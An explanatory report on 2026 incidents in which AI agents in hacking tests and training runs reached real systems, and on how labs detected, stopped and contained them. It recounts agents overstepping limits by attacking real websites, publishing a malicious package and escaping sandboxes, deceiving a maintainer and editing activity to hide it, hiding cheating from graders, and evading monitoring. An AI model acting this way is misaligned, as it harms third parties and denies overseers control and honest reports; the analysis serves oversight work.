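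In the first case, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real website and attacked it in four runs. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs the model eventually recognized that the system was real, but that did not make it stop.

In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious Python package on the public registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026.

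In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself once it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents dates from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It found all three cases by the next day and notified the affected organizations on July 27. The two it could reach had not detected anything themselves. In response, Anthropic is expanding its monitoring of test transcripts, checking its vendors more strictly, and discussing an outside review with METR.

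### A test with the internet switched on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents open internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents needed it to download tools, and that a capable human attacker would have it too. The agents ran in virtual machines, and none tried to break out. But agents went beyond the scope of their task, which was to attack a simulated network and not real people. AISI had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people or to limit how they used the internet. It had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions.

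AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in one of its 35 runs, and Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs. The 19 actions were not independent, because most came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents reused accounts and files it had left behind.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI admits, however, that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

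The activity began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data, and staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents while they worked, but is now adding it. It also now requires a reason for giving agents internet access and is building narrower network controls for these tests.

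### Australian government websites and the September training run

OpenAI's models also gained unintended access to Australian government websites during internal training and testing, according to The Geek's Russian-language account, *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized and admitted that the company had responded inadequately. The account is too short to show whether the models overcame a control or no control blocked them, what they did on the sites, or how long they had access.

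On September 20, another OpenAI model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during a training run, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent contacted an outside chatbot. Someone acknowledged an alert about the incident within three minutes, but the run continued for over two hours.

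OpenAI had announced a rule in August that should have prevented such a delay. Responders to a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI may not have classed this alert as severe. It was acknowledged quickly, but the activity was not stopped quickly. The company then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on October 1.

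### Detection and stopping times

| Case | Time before detection | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 days from the first entry into production to the July 19 alert | 5 hours 34 minutes until responders began stopping runs |
| Anthropic | About three months for the earliest case | Anthropic found the cases in old transcripts and stopped all hacking tests the same day |
| AISI | Up to three days | About one hour |
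| OpenAI, September | Not known; someone acknowledged the alert within three minutes | More than two hours |

The second column is at least as important as the first, because agents act quickly. The Hugging Face case involved 17,613 actions between July 9 and 13, an average of roughly 150 to 190 per hour. At the lower rate, an agent can take 300 actions during a two-hour delay and over 800 in five and a half hours. Many of those actions would be harmless, but it takes only one to copy a credential.

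A person has to decide to stop, and that was the weak point at OpenAI. On June 27 the monitoring worked and responders identified the right evaluation, but they let it continue. AISI's staff had less purpose-built monitoring, yet they stopped everything within an hour because they treated the first suspicious transfer as an emergency.

### Setup errors or the models' conduct

The agents had to overcome very different obstacles. Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open by mistake, and AISI's agents used one they had been given deliberately. In July, OpenAI's agents exploited flaws that nobody had known about. In the September run, OpenAI made the configuration error, but the agent still had to find and use it.

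Anthropic regards its own cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its prompt told the models they were offline and gave them a target to attack, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. Rosenquist (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training Again Due to Escaped AI*, blames the companies more generally. He doubts that AI developers, however brilliant technically, understand cybersecurity well enough.

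The Hugging Face case also provides good evidence for this view. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages to one another. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). He thought it was working out, somewhat cautiously, what it could do.

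OpenAI later repeated the test with the scaffold and instructions its customers use. In preliminary experiments, this setup could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level.

OpenAI treats the incident as a problem with the models' behavior as well as a setup error. Its summary describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. When the company reviewed earlier training, it found that one training run behind the research model had made the model more likely to probe its environment in forbidden ways. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a simulated social network, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched the system, discovered that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to change the timestamp. The reward it received for completing the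 task made similar behavior more likely in later tasks.

The models also sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. OpenAI found little evidence that the models tried to deceive human reviewers, and none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors use.

Anthropic's cases also involve more than a false statement in a prompt. Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that its target was real. Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish its package, so it looked for a phone number to use for the account and tried to get money to pay for the number. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realized by then that this was no longer just an exercise. But unlike the professionals in Lin and colleagues' study, Claude had only its prompt to go on, and the prompt did not limit where it could look.

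AISI's case is the hardest to explain as a setup error, because the internet access was intentional. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but in others it had the instructions it needed and still went outside the scope. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* presents the case as part of a growing problem of control. Willison quotes a more cautious passage from AISI's technical report, according to which it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people. If it thought they were fictional, its deception is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real.

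Setup errors explain how most of the agents reached real systems, but they don't fully explain what the agents did there. An open connection allows an agent to deceive a maintainer but doesn't make it do so. But in these tests the models had been told to attack something, their safeguards were off, and the tasks were often very hard. The tests are therefore poor evidence of how often an agent would behave this way while fixing a developer's code.

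A very low rate can still matter at scale. Suppose an agent attacks outside systems in one run in ten under test conditions, and better instructions cut that rate by 99%, to one in 1,000. In a million runs, it would still happen about 1,000 times. A company that runs agents at that scale needs a boundary that contains them even when the instructions fail.

Better behavior by the model would also help when containment fails. Of the three models, only Anthropic's newest stopped once it recognized a real target, which Anthropic finds somewhat encouraging. But that model faced a different exercise from the other two, and it stopped in a single run, after it had already broken into a company's application. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions.

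### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic announced its main changes on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted hacking tests with outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also lists stronger security protocols and organizational changes. In October the company began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, which cites TechCrunch.

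OpenAI's August plan was to put high-risk agents in virtual machines with two separate layers of network control, so that an agent could no longer escape through a single flaw. The company also expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write down while they work. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be right, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for, and an alert would have helped only if someone had stopped the run. OpenAI acknowledges that the higher security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

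After the September escape, OpenAI moved its most advanced training offline, and the models now practice on a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how the company then had its strongest models try to break out of the new environments. They succeeded in several ways. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's findings that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The agents also found ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it found and tightened its network restrictions.

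In the statement that The Tribune quotes, OpenAI adds that its tests found no easy way for the agents to get online while hiding their actions from its monitoring. This assurance is narrow, because there could still be routes that take more effort to exploit, or routes that monitors would detect but that stay open until someone acts. Still, the tests were much better evidence than the assumption, before July, that a package service would pass on only packages.

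By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents. The incidents that have been publicly described in detail are therefore only a small part of the total, and may not be typical.

### Safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed using safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Regulators of nuclear plants and railways have long required something similar. For an agent, the main claim might be that it can't affect anything outside its test environment. The developer would then have to support each claim that the main one depends on.

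For OpenAI's July tests, such an argument could have looked like this:

1. The agent's container has no way to reach other systems except through the package service.
2. The package service passes on packages and nothing else.
3. If either of these claims turns out to be false, monitoring will detect it, and someone will stop the run before the agent causes harm.

By July 7, when the tests resumed, OpenAI had evidence against two of these claims. Agents had reached the internet through the package service in May and taken control of that service in June, which undermined the second claim. Staff had received an alert on June 27 and let the run continue, which undermined the third. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it found but had no good reason to think they were the last ones. Different teams seem to have known these facts separately, and writing a safety case might have led someone to combine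 them.

A safety case can also give false confidence, because its author is usually the company that wants to start the run. It might assume that two controls fail independently when both depend on the same service. Outside reviewers could look for such assumptions, but they would need access to the company's internal systems and enough time for testing. The safety case also has to be revised whenever the model or its environment changes. AISI once judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and by its own account it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

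### Four deployments

The same model can be much easier to contain in one setting than in another, and where an agent runs also determines who can stop it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and customer use.

#### In the AI company's cloud

When the developer uses a cloud version of a coding agent, the AI company provides the container or virtual machine and decides which network settings she can choose. She decides which files to upload and which accounts to connect, and she can cancel the task. The company can shut down the machine or block the model for all its customers at once. It can also use the filters and automatic reviews that were missing in the July tests.

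The agent can't reach her laptop directly, but it can still harm her project. It may leak the code she uploaded or damage whatever her connected accounts let it change. If her code-hosting service automatically installs new code on a live system, stopping the cloud machine won't undo an installation that has already happened. A flaw in the company's sandbox could also affect many customers at once.

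#### On a personal laptop

On her own laptop, the developer sets the boundary, although she may accept the agent's default settings. She can close the program or switch off the laptop, and the AI company can refuse further requests to the model. But she probably won't notice that anything needs stopping while she is at lunch.

Cutting off the model stops the agent from making new decisions, but programs it has already started may keep running. If the agent started a job on a company server with the user's SSH key, switching off her laptop won't necessarily end that job. She also has to replace any credentials the agent may have copied.

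Without a sandbox, damage could extend to almost anything her account can open. The strict policy described earlier mostly limits it to her project, unless she later runs a flawed program that the agent wrote.

#### In a company's systems

A company's administrators use accounts, network rules and credentials to limit what an agent can do. The security team can stop an agent by ending its process, but it may also have to revoke the agent's credentials on every system. This is much easier if each agent has its own credentials, because revoking a shared one stops every agent that uses it.

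OpenAI's experience shows why ending an agent's process isn't enough. On July 19, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. A company therefore has to search for files, accounts and scheduled jobs that an agent may have left behind, and may need to rebuild the affected machines.

The remaining damage can affect customers' data and live services, as in Lemkin's case. It can also affect other organizations if the agent can reach their systems over the network. Those organizations can usually block the agent's access but can't stop the agent itself. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access three days before it told the public and a week before OpenAI identified the agents as its own.

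#### Inside an AI laboratory

A laboratory sets the boundary for its own agents and monitors them, but it also wants the research results. Its researchers and security staff can stop an agent, and OpenAI is building tools to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert. Stopping a large training run is expensive, though, so the people who decide whether to stop it have a reason to hope that an alert is false.

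An agent in an AI lab may also have access to more dangerous systems than one elsewhere. It might interfere with the training of later models, copy the weights of current ones, or disable the monitoring of its own actions. Even agents that were only trying to pass a test obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool in July.

That monitoring also had gaps in ordinary internal use. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports on a pilot review by METR. Only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring. The reviewers also found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not verified this.

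Close observation can work, though. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked on long tasks for a limited group inside the company. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed, so OpenAI paused access to it. The company built new tests from those failures and began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. It then restored limited access and gave users more ways to see and control what the model was doing.
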